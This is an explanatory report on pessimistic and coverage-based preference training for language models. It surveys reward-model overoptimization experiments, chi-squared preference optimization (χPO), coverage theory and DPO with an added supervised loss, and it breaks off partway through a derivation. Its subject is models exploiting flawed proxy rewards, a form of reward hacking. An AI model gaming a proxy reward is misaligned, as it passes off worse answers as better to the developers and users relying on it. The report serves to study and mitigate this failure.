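# Pessimistic and coverage-based preference optimization for language models: what the theory promises and what the experiments show

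## What problem do these algorithms address, and what do they promise?

Pessimistic and coverage-based preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on human preferences. The methods come from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose well using only a fixed record of past choices and their results. They address overoptimization, in which the score that training maximizes keeps rising while the real quality of the model's answers falls. Standard methods try to prevent this by keeping the model close to its starting point, but experiments since 2022 suggest that this is often not enough. Pessimistic and coverage-based methods come with proofs that, under stated assumptions, the trained model will do nearly as well as any model whose answers the data cover well.

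### Preference data and the two standard methods

Preference training starts from a language model that has gone through pretraining and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. This starting model is called the reference policy, written π₀. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions in situations. Here the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. Each example in the preference data has a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response a judge preferred. The theory usually assumes that both responses came from π₀.

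A label only compares two responses, so the methods need a link between comparisons and quality. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward r(x, y) scores the quality of response y to prompt x, and nobody observes it directly. The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the first is preferred to the second. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because only differences matter, adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

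Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proceeds in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model r̂, usually a language model with a single number as its output, so that the Bradley-Terry formula makes the observed labels as likely as possible. This is maximum likelihood estimation. Then they train the language model to maximize

average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

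Both averages are over the responses of π, the model being trained. The estimate r̂ scores each response, the KL term measures how far π has moved from the reference policy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The whole second term, including β, is the KL penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one subtracts one reward from another. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the language model:

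loss = − log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and β again controls how far the model should move for a given strength of preference. The quantity β log[ π / π₀ ] acts as an implicit reward. The loss has no separate KL term, and training does not sample responses from the model.

### The first measurements of overoptimization

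People had often noticed overoptimization before anyone measured it carefully, because tracking true quality through a training run takes a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters, whose score, the gold reward, stood for true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred, and training had access to the gold reward only through these labels. The researchers used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or Best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

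In both cases the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell while the proxy reward went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

Best-of-N: gold reward = d (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b·log d)

The constant a sets the initial gain per unit of distance, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For Best-of-N, the curve peaks at d = a/2b with a height of a²/4b, so halving b doubles both. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models allowed more optimization before the decline began. The team chose the form of the Best-of-N curve from runs with N up to 1,000, a KL distance of about 6, and the curve then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL distance of about 10.

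The finding about the KL penalty is the most awkward one for the methods in this report. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its size, the model reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL distance but no measurably higher gold reward, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. It therefore doesn't prove that KL penalties are useless, but it is evidence against treating them as a remedy. The experimental design is also limited because a gold reward model captures the gap between the proxy and the source of the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

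In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with other loss functions. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and measured quality as the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Under the loosest constraints, the best model appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made it worse. The decline was worst for the smallest model, while IPO at 6.9 billion parameters showed little or no decline. Gao and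 colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for that exact formula.

A small example shows how this can happen without a reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two conflicting labels, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the first two responses have equal probability. A model that splits its answers evenly between them reaches that minimum, but so does a model that always gives the third response, which is absent from the data. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on an artificial task with a single preference pair. All three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the probability of the sequences in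 the pair fell. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the space of possible responses, so the loss normally leaves models free to favor responses outside the data.

Neither set of experiments established how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they found no clean rule. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy may move. Best-of-N sampling gives the intuition. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the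 mean, and Best-of-N moves the policy a KL distance of roughly log N. Gain therefore grows with the square root of distance until there are too few comparisons to tell which draw is best.

On noiseless labels, this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward across dataset sizes. Plain log M did almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the tests could not distinguish the two. The more robust result is that peak gold reward grows far more slowly than M or its square root. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model and did not train a policy, so they do not show whether the rule holds in training.

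Aouad and colleagues analyze an ideal proxy that assigns each response its expected reward given the comparisons. A response that never appeared in a comparison gets the average reward. For this proxy, they prove a lower bound on the gain that levels off, rather than falling, as the permitted distance grows. In this idealized setting, limited data limit how much the model can improve but do not force a decline.

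### Coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) begin *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by asking whether overoptimization happens because the preference data lack the necessary information or because the algorithms use the data poorly. If the data lack the information, only new labels would help. Collecting fresh feedback during training reduces the problem, but it is costly and often impractical. Offline reinforcement learning theory points toward the second explanation by measuring how much information a dataset provides about a particular policy.

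The usual measure is the coverage coefficient:

C(π) = average, over the responses of π, of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

The numerator is the probability of a response under the policy of interest, and the denominator is its probability under the policy that produced the data. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer with probability 0.01 and a new policy always gives it. The coefficient is then 1/0.01, or 100. The KL distance is the natural logarithm of the same ratio, about 4.6. If the reference policy gives the answer with probability 0.0001 instead, the coefficient rises to 10,000, while the KL distance only doubles to 9.2.

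The coefficient matters because reward models are accurate where there are data. With 1,000 pairs of responses to one prompt, an answer of probability 0.01 will turn up about 20 times, and an answer of probability 0.0001 will most likely not turn up at all. A standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) makes the connection exact:

average error of r̂ on the responses of π ≤ √( C(π) × mean squared error of r̂ on the responses of π₀ )

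If the typical error on the reference policy's own responses is 0.1, the average error for a policy with a coefficient of 100 could be as large as 1, which may well exceed the difference between a good and a bad answer. The inequality gives a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller if the reward model generalizes well. But optimization searches for responses with high estimated reward, so it will find responses that the reward model overestimates.

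### Pessimism

The standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means valuing each option at the low end of what the data allow. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.6, give or take 0.03, and another has an estimate of 0.9, give or take 0.5. An algorithm that compares only the estimates picks the second. A pessimistic one compares 0.57 with 0.4 and picks the first. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) builds such an algorithm by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Online algorithms often add the same quantity as a bonus to encourage exploration, but a learner with a fixed dataset cannot explore.

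The proof that this works is short. Suppose that the pessimistic value of every policy lies below its true value, and take any other policy as a comparator. The true value of the chosen policy is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the comparator's pessimistic value because the algorithm chose the policy with the highest one. The comparator's pessimistic value is below its true value by no more than the uncertainty about the comparator. So the chosen policy's shortfall is bounded by that uncertainty, which depends on how well the data cover the comparator, and uncertainty about all the other policies doesn't affect the bound. Without pessimism it does, since the algorithm may have chosen a policy because its estimate was wrong.

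This is the difference between a single-policy and an all-policy guarantee. Leaving aside constants and a factor for the complexity of the model, the two bounds on the shortfall look like this for n comparisons:

Single-policy: √( C(comparator) / n )

All-policy: √( largest C(π) among all policies that training could reach / n )

With 100,000 comparisons and a comparator whose coefficient is 10, the single-policy bound is 0.01. If training could also reach a policy with a coefficient of a billion, the all-policy bound is 100, which is uninformative when rewards run from 0 to 1. Language models can reach such policies. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half under the reference policy, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a model that always gave this response would have a coefficient of about 10³⁰.

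Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained model will be nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, though not necessarily the best possible. Huang and colleagues point out that such a guarantee also means training never leaves the model much worse than it was at the start, because the reference policy always has a coverage coefficient of exactly 1. Developers who have seen quality fall during preference training may find this protection more useful.

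### From linear rewards to language models

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, brought pessimism to preference data with an algorithm called pessimistic maximum likelihood. They assumed that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known list of numerical features of the prompt and response and θ is an unknown list of weights. In a language model, φ might be the output of the second-to-last layer.

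1. Estimate θ from the comparisons by ordinary maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a region around the estimate that contains the true θ with high probability. The region is narrow in directions that many comparisons have tested and wide in the others.
3. Score each policy by its average reward under the worst θ in the region.
4. Return the policy with the best score.

For this procedure they proved a single-policy bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also showed that plain maximum likelihood can fail in the same setting, with a case that has one prompt and four responses:

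| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, and the remaining one is between B and C. C is better than B by 1, but the judge still prefers B with a probability of about 27%. When that happens, the only evidence about the first weight has the wrong sign. Maximum likelihood then makes that weight positive, and the policy picks A or B and loses about 1 in reward compared with D. Collecting more comparisons of A and B doesn't correct the mistake, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

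The pessimistic version avoids this failure. A and B both depend on the first weight, which rests on a single label, so the algorithm penalizes them heavily. D never appears in the data, but its reward is just the second weight, which every comparison of A with B measures. The algorithm can therefore choose D with confidence, and its loss vanishes as n grows. Zhu and colleagues simulated the case with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times, and the two methods behaved as the theory predicts. The example is constructed, and maximum likelihood would eventually have recovered if a fixed share of the comparisons had set B against C. Still, it shows that predicting the labels accurately does not guarantee a good policy, and that coverage in the theory can mean coverage of features, which is a weaker requirement than having the response itself in the data.

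This procedure could not run on a language model without changes. The region in step 2 relies on fixed features and a linear reward, but developers normally train the whole reward network. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues could prove only an error bound with a term that does not shrink to zero as data accumulate. Steps 3 and 4 require a search over all policies, with a worst-case reward for each. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier pessimistic algorithms in general as either limited to linear settings or dependent on steps that nobody can compute at this scale.

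Zhu and colleagues suggested that the existing penalty for moving away from the reference policy might already be a usable substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the model near the data, and they offered their analysis as a rationale for it. Huang and colleagues later argued that this KL penalty is provably too weak to replace pessimism. The early-stopping result of Gao and colleagues is consistent with that view but does not settle the question.

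There are four ways to turn the theory into a training method. The first changes the penalty. Huang and colleagues replace the logarithm in DPO to impose a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio itself. The second adds a loss. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a pessimistic objective reduces to DPO plus an ordinary supervised loss on responses that the data cover, such as the preferred ones. The third keeps RLHF as it is but lowers the reward wherever it is uncertain, for instance where several separately trained reward models disagree. The fourth keeps the reward unchanged and restricts training to responses that the data cover.

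## What does a chi-squared penalty change, and did it beat DPO and standard RLHF?

A chi-squared penalty limits how much training can raise the probability of any single response, and does so far more tightly than a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues added this penalty to DPO by changing one function in the loss, creating chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. In their summarization test, χPO and DPO tied at the usual settings, but χPO held up much better when the penalty was weak or training ran long. In a separate experiment, RLHF with a chi-squared penalty produced slightly higher quality than RLHF with a KL penalty, and its results were more consistent from run to run. Both experiments used models of 1 to 1.4 billion parameters.

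### From the penalty to a loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, with the coverage coefficient C(π) in place of the KL distance:

average of r̂(x, y) − β · C(π)

The penalty on each response is now β times the ratio of its new probability to its old one, whereas the KL penalty is β times the logarithm of that ratio. If a response becomes 1,000 times more likely, its penalty is 1,000β instead of 6.9β. Definitions of the chi-squared divergence differ from C(π) by a constant and sometimes a factor of two, but neither difference matters here.

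With a chi-squared penalty alone, DPO's method of recovering the reward from the optimal policy fails. The optimal policy's probability ratio increases linearly with the reward, except that responses for which the ratio would be negative get a probability of exactly zero. Two such responses may have very different rewards, but the policy doesn't distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues get around this by keeping a KL penalty alongside the new one. Their mixed chi-squared penalty is

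β · ½ C(π) + β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL part keeps every probability above zero, because removing the last trace of a response never pays. Writing z for the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), the best policy now satisfies

r(x, y) = β (z + log z) + a term that depends on the prompt alone

The prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, just as it does for DPO, and the loss becomes

loss = − log σ( clip[ β φ(z⁺) − β φ(z⁻) ] ), where φ(z) = z + log z

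Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. Apart from the clipping, χPO differs from DPO only in using z + log z instead of log z. The weight on the KL term can be much smaller without affecting the guarantee, as long as it is positive.

The extra z makes little difference for responses that become rarer. At z = 0.01, φ is −4.60 and the logarithm is −4.61. The difference is large for responses that become likelier: at z = 100, φ is 104.6 and the logarithm is only 4.6. A modest rise in probability therefore corresponds to a large reward, which limits how much the best policy raises a response's probability. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under the mixed penalty, the multiplier stays below 11.

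The loss clips the implicit reward difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. True rewards lie between 0 and R, so they cannot differ by more than R, and a larger implicit difference must be an error. Once a pair's difference passes the clipping limit, its loss is constant and the pair stops influencing the policy.

The ratio z for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it grows quickly with length. If training makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, z is about 130. At β = 0.05, the implicit reward is then 0.24 under DPO and 6.8 under χPO. The same β therefore keeps a χPO policy much closer to the reference policy than a DPO policy, which matters when interpreting the experiments.

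### How the penalty cancels the reward error

The case for this particular penalty rests on a lemma about how reward errors transfer from one policy to another. The lemma measures the error in the difference between two rewards:

error = [ r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) ] − [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ]

Let ε be the typical size (root mean square) of this error when both responses come from the reference policy. Now let y come from some other policy π, while y′ still comes from the reference policy. The lemma then gives

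average size of the error ≤ ε · √C(π)

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again, now in terms of what comparisons can measure. It means that the learned reward can overstate the quality of the trained policy by up to ε√C(π). The objective also subtracts a penalty proportional to C(π), which grows faster. Ignoring constant factors, the overstatement that survives the penalty is at most

ε√C(π) − β C(π) ≤ ε² / 4β

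The left side is a downward parabola in √C(π) with a maximum of ε²/4β. The bound therefore doesn't depend on C(π) and holds however far the trained policy has moved.

A KL penalty can be too small to offset the possible reward error. Suppose ε = 0.1, β = 0.1 and a policy always gives an answer that has probability 0.0001 under the reference policy. Then C(π) is 10,000, and the reward error could be as large as 10. The chi-squared penalty is 1,000, but the KL penalty is only 0.92, and the gap between the possible error and the KL penalty grows for rarer answers. Huang and colleagues call KL regularization too weak in this sense, though this is a worst-case comparison.

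The argument also assumes an explicit reward model and a policy that maximizes the penalized reward, and χPO has neither. Huang and colleagues use a second lemma to show that any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward βφ(z) under the mixed penalty, because φ is the derivative of that penalty. Minimizing the χPO loss therefore has the same effect as fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it with the mixed penalty, so the cancellation also holds for χPO.

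### The guarantee

The main theorem makes four assumptions. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the language model can represent the best policy for the mixed objective, and no implicit reward difference exceeds some limit V. Language models may not satisfy all of these. If they hold, then with high probability the trained policy's shortfall against every comparator at once is, up to a constant,

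shortfall ≤ ε √C(comparator) + β · C(comparator) + ε² / β

with ε = V · e^(2R) · √( log(number of policies) / n )

The first term is the reward error on the comparator's responses, which no choice of β can remove. The second is the bias from the penalty, which makes the comparator look worse than it is, so training may not choose it. The third is the overoptimization that remains after the cancellation. Raising β increases the bias and reduces overoptimization.

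Suppose ε is 0.01 and the comparator's coverage coefficient C is 10. Setting β to ε/√C, about 0.003, makes each of the three terms about 0.03. At β = 0.1 the bias alone is 1, which makes the bound useless if rewards run from 0 to 1, and at β = 0.0001 the overoptimization term is 1. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing β well, and the best choice depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β to ε doesn't require knowing C, but the bound then grows with C rather than √C. In this example it rises from about 0.09 to 0.14.

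The factor e^(2R) is about 7 when the largest reward is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. This factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a much better response wins almost every time, so the labels give little information about how much better it is. Huang and colleagues note that earlier analyses contain the same factor.

χPO's guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a reward function describes people's preferences. Real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and then no reward function describes them. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee for this goal. They construct two cases in which the best policy never gives a response more than twice its reference probability, yet any algorithm stays a fixed distance from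 the goal in at least one of them, however many comparisons it has. This happens because showing that a policy is unbeaten requires data about the policies that might beat it. They also offer an iterative version of χPO for this setting, and its guarantee requires more than single-policy coverage but less than all-policy coverage.

Wrong labels also violate the assumptions. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which reduces the influence of a single bad label. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to an outcome that a corrupted label records, the logarithmic loss is 6.9, while the squared loss cannot exceed 1.

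The same change helps when annotators protect their privacy by flipping some labels at random. At a standard privacy setting, 27% of labels flip, and the method corrects for this by multiplying the labels by about 2.2. Zhou and colleagues keep the single-policy guarantee in both situations. They also show that corruption does more harm after the random flipping than before it, which makes sense because the correction then magnifies the corrupted labels too. They present the work as theoretical and list no experiments among their contributions, so it extends the guarantee but adds no evidence about how χPO performs.

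### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two penalties with one prompt, four possible responses and n comparisons. The table below uses n = 10 and descriptive names for the responses. Each of the two rare responses has probability 1/(2n), or 0.05, under the reference policy. The learner is given two candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. The functions are identical for the safe response and the filler but differ in which rare response is good and which is bad.

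Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, so there is a chance of about 12% (0.9²⁰) that neither rare response appears. The data then fit both reward functions equally well. Suppose that training settles on the wrong one. DPO and χPO learn the same wrong reward and differ only in how they turn it into probabilities. At β = 0.1 the results are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO probability | χPO probability |
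|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.723 |
| Good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.937 | 0.259 |
| Filler | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

In DPO's solution, the factor e^(reward/β) is e⁵ (about 148) times larger for the bad response than for the safe one, which outweighs the bad response being ten times rarer. χPO makes the bad response 5.2 times likelier and the safe one 1.4 times likelier, so the safe response remains more likely.

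The average true reward is 0.03 for the DPO policy and 0.36 for the χPO policy. Always giving the safe response would earn 0.5, so DPO falls short by about 0.47, χPO by about 0.14, and the reference policy by 0.20. At this setting, χPO improved the reference model and DPO made it much worse.

In real DPO training, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses can both fall, and the example reproduces this too. The data contain only the safe response and the filler, and DPO makes both less likely. χPO makes the safe response more likely.

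Comparing the methods at the same β exaggerates χPO's advantage, because a given β constrains χPO more than DPO. With the best β for each method, about 0.56 for DPO and 0.13 for χPO, their losses are 0.165 and 0.127, so χPO is still ahead but by much less. χPO can still overoptimize, and at β = 0.02 it puts about 97% of its probability on the bad response. But it tolerates a wider range of settings. It improves on the reference policy whenever β is above about 0.06, while DPO needs a β above about 0.29.

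With more comparisons the relative advantage grows. The rare responses become rarer as n rises, so the chance of missing both stays at about 12 to 14%. These are the losses when that happens and each method has its best β:

| Comparisons | DPO loss | χPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

DPO's loss also shrinks in this example, so the example alone does not show that tuning β cannot fix DPO. To show that, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the others. A large β now prevents DPO from learning this small preference, and a small β leads to overoptimization on the first prompt. For any β, DPO's loss is at least a constant divided by log n with a probability of at least 6%. Halving a loss of that form can require squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand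 to a million. χPO's loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. DPO with an added SFT loss also fails in the two-prompt case.

These cases show that a KL penalty can fail where a chi-squared penalty succeeds. They depend on two rare responses, two candidate reward functions and an unlucky choice between them, so they do not show how often this happens in practice.

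### The summarization test

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and trained it with each method using the same learning rate and other shared settings. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates against that baseline in percent at the end of training, averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the data.

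| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is the standard setup for DPO, and the 0.7-point difference between the methods there is well within the noise. Both methods also get their best result in that row, so a developer who tuned both over this grid would have gained almost nothing by switching from DPO to χPO. In every other row, χPO's lead is larger than the noise. With the weak penalty, DPO's summaries end up losing nearly every comparison, while χPO's still win about half.

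A developer who can't reliably measure quality during training might value this tolerance highly, but the experiment probably overstates it. At a given β, χPO applies DPO's full KL penalty plus a chi-squared penalty, and the measurements confirm that χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy. A fairer test would also have run DPO with larger values of β, to see whether it could match χPO's stability by staying equally close. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by only a factor of ten.

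Stopping DPO early is another alternative. In the two-epoch runs, DPO's win rate peaked at about half an epoch and then fell, while χPO's kept improving and leveled off during the second epoch. This agrees with what Rafailov and colleagues saw in DPO under loose constraints. The table includes only final models, so it doesn't show DPO's win rate at its peak. Finding that peak, however, requires a reliable measure of quality during training.

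χPO also got worse with long training. At β = 0.05 its win rate fell from 56.5% after one epoch to 48.0% after four. The theorem describes the policy that minimizes the loss, and more epochs should normally bring training closer to that policy, so the decline is not what one would hope to see. Nor does it fit the expected role of β. The theory predicts more overoptimization under a weaker penalty, but after four epochs the model with the weaker penalty scored higher, at 51.6%. With three seeds, this last difference could be partly chance.

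Huang and colleagues call these evaluations preliminary, and they compared χPO only with DPO. The results support the claim that χPO degrades more slowly than DPO at the same β, but they do not show that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

### A chi-squared penalty in RLHF

Huang and colleagues also analyze a version of RLHF that uses the same penalty directly. It fits a reward model in the usual way, then optimizes the policy with a chi-squared penalty slightly modified to cap how much it penalizes any single response. The guarantee is similar but no longer depends on the limit V. They didn't test this version.

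Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrived at a chi-squared penalty by another route and did test it. They assume only that the learned reward, or proxy, correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's responses. If ρ is that correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · (C(π) − 1) ) ]

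With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a coverage coefficient of 5, the true gain is at least 1. If the same proxy gain comes with a coefficient of 26, the bound drops to −1.25, and training may have done harm. The bound doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so it also covers proxies that are wrong for reasons other than a shortage of data. It doesn't guarantee that any policy has a positive bound, and in some cases the safest policy under the bound is the reference policy itself.

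For the language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a supervised fine-tuned Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with just 70 million parameters, which they trained on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and preferences. A reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the gold reward. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and tried a range of penalty strengths with five seeds each. These are the results for the best strength of each penalty, with win rates against the starting model as judged by GPT-4o mini:

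| Training | Median gold reward | Median win rate (%) | Range of win rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.37 | – | – |
| PPO, no penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 | – | – |
| PPO, KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 51.50 | 11.93 to 53.75 |
| PPO, chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 52.83 | 51.98 to 53.98 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. Training without a penalty badly damaged the model, and either penalty prevented most or all of the damage. The chi-squared penalty gave the higher median on both measures, but its advantage of 0.13 in gold reward is only half the standard deviation of the KL runs. The clearest difference is that one of the five KL runs collapsed to a win rate of 12%, while none of the five chi-squared runs did. This suggests that the chi-squared penalty is more reliable, but there are too few runs to establish it.

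Both penalties were also tested with a limited proxy. It had a twentieth of the policy's parameters, and the best median win rate was less than 3 percentage points above 50%. The comparison uses the best strength for each penalty, which a developer could not have identified this way without the gold reward.

There is a more technical reason for caution about the KL baseline. RLHF implementations commonly subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy learns to avoid sampling costly responses. Laidlaw and colleagues instead added these terms directly to the PPO loss, for each sampled response with ratio z:

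KL: λ ( log z + 1/z − 1 )

Chi-squared: λ ( z + 1/z − 2 )

The averages of these terms equal the two divergences, as they point out, but the gradients do not match. Differentiating a term on responses the policy has already sampled ignores how training changes which responses it samples. For the KL term, a short calculation shows that this gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. This divergence penalizes a policy for abandoning the reference policy's responses but does little to stop it from adopting new, improbable ones. If a policy follows the reference policy half the time and gives one bizarre answer the other half, its reversed divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69, however improbable that answer was under the reference policy. The usual KL penalty keeps growing as the answer becomes less probable under the reference policy.

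The chi-squared term behaves better under the same treatment because its gradient contains half the gradient of C(π) as well as the same reversed KL gradient. The experiment's baseline may therefore have been weaker than the KL penalty of standard RLHF. Roughly, the experiment shows that adding a chi-squared part to a reversed KL penalty helps somewhat.

Laidlaw and colleagues also studied tasks in which a policy acts over many steps rather than giving a single response. In these tasks, a penalty can compare either the actions two policies choose in each situation or the situations they end up in, and the choice matters. In a simulation of insulin dosing, one policy gave only slightly smaller doses than another at each step, but the resulting blood sugar levels were dangerously different. The researchers prove that a penalty on actions alone, whether chi-squared or KL, cannot guarantee an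 improvement in true reward in such tasks.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared both kinds of penalty in four simulated tasks without language models: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world. Penalties on the situations reached gave the best result in all four. The best chi-squared penalty beat the best KL penalty in every task except pandemic policy, where KL won. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, a penalty on the situations reached is equivalent to the other kind, so the distinction does not affect the language model results. They expect it to matter once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools, where the model's actions change its later inputs.

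## Does adding a supervised loss to DPO protect against overoptimization?

The DPO loss can fall while the model shifts probability to responses that nobody compared. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred responses fixes this one weakness. Liu and colleagues derived the combination from a pessimistic objective and called it regularized preference optimization (RPO). That objective has a single-policy guarantee, but the guarantee carries over to RPO only under a convexity condition that language models do not meet. In tests from 2024 and 2025 on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the added loss usually helped a little, and most of the gains were within sampling error.

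### From a worst-case reward to an SFT loss

Nobody knows how to construct Zhu and colleagues' region of plausible reward functions for a neural network, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a trade-off. Their algorithm returns the policy π that maximizes

minimum over r of { η · [ average of r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ] + L(r) }

Here y comes from π, y′ comes from a fixed baseline policy, and L(r) is the usual maximum likelihood loss of the reward function r on the labels. The baseline is needed because labels only provide information about differences between rewards. For each policy, the minimum selects a reward function that gives the policy a low reward relative to the baseline without fitting the labels much worse. Suppose two reward functions fit the labels equally well, but one gives an unseen response a reward of 1 and the other gives it 0. The minimum uses the 0, so a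 policy gains nothing by choosing that response. If a low reward would contradict many labels, it would raise L(r), so the minimum stays close to the ordinary estimate. The weight η sets the degree of pessimism.

This objective still requires a new worst-case reward function for every policy. Four steps turn it into a loss that developers can use:

1. Swap the order, so that the algorithm first finds the best policy for each reward function and then minimizes over reward functions.
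2. For a fixed r, use the known solution of the KL-penalized problem. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses.
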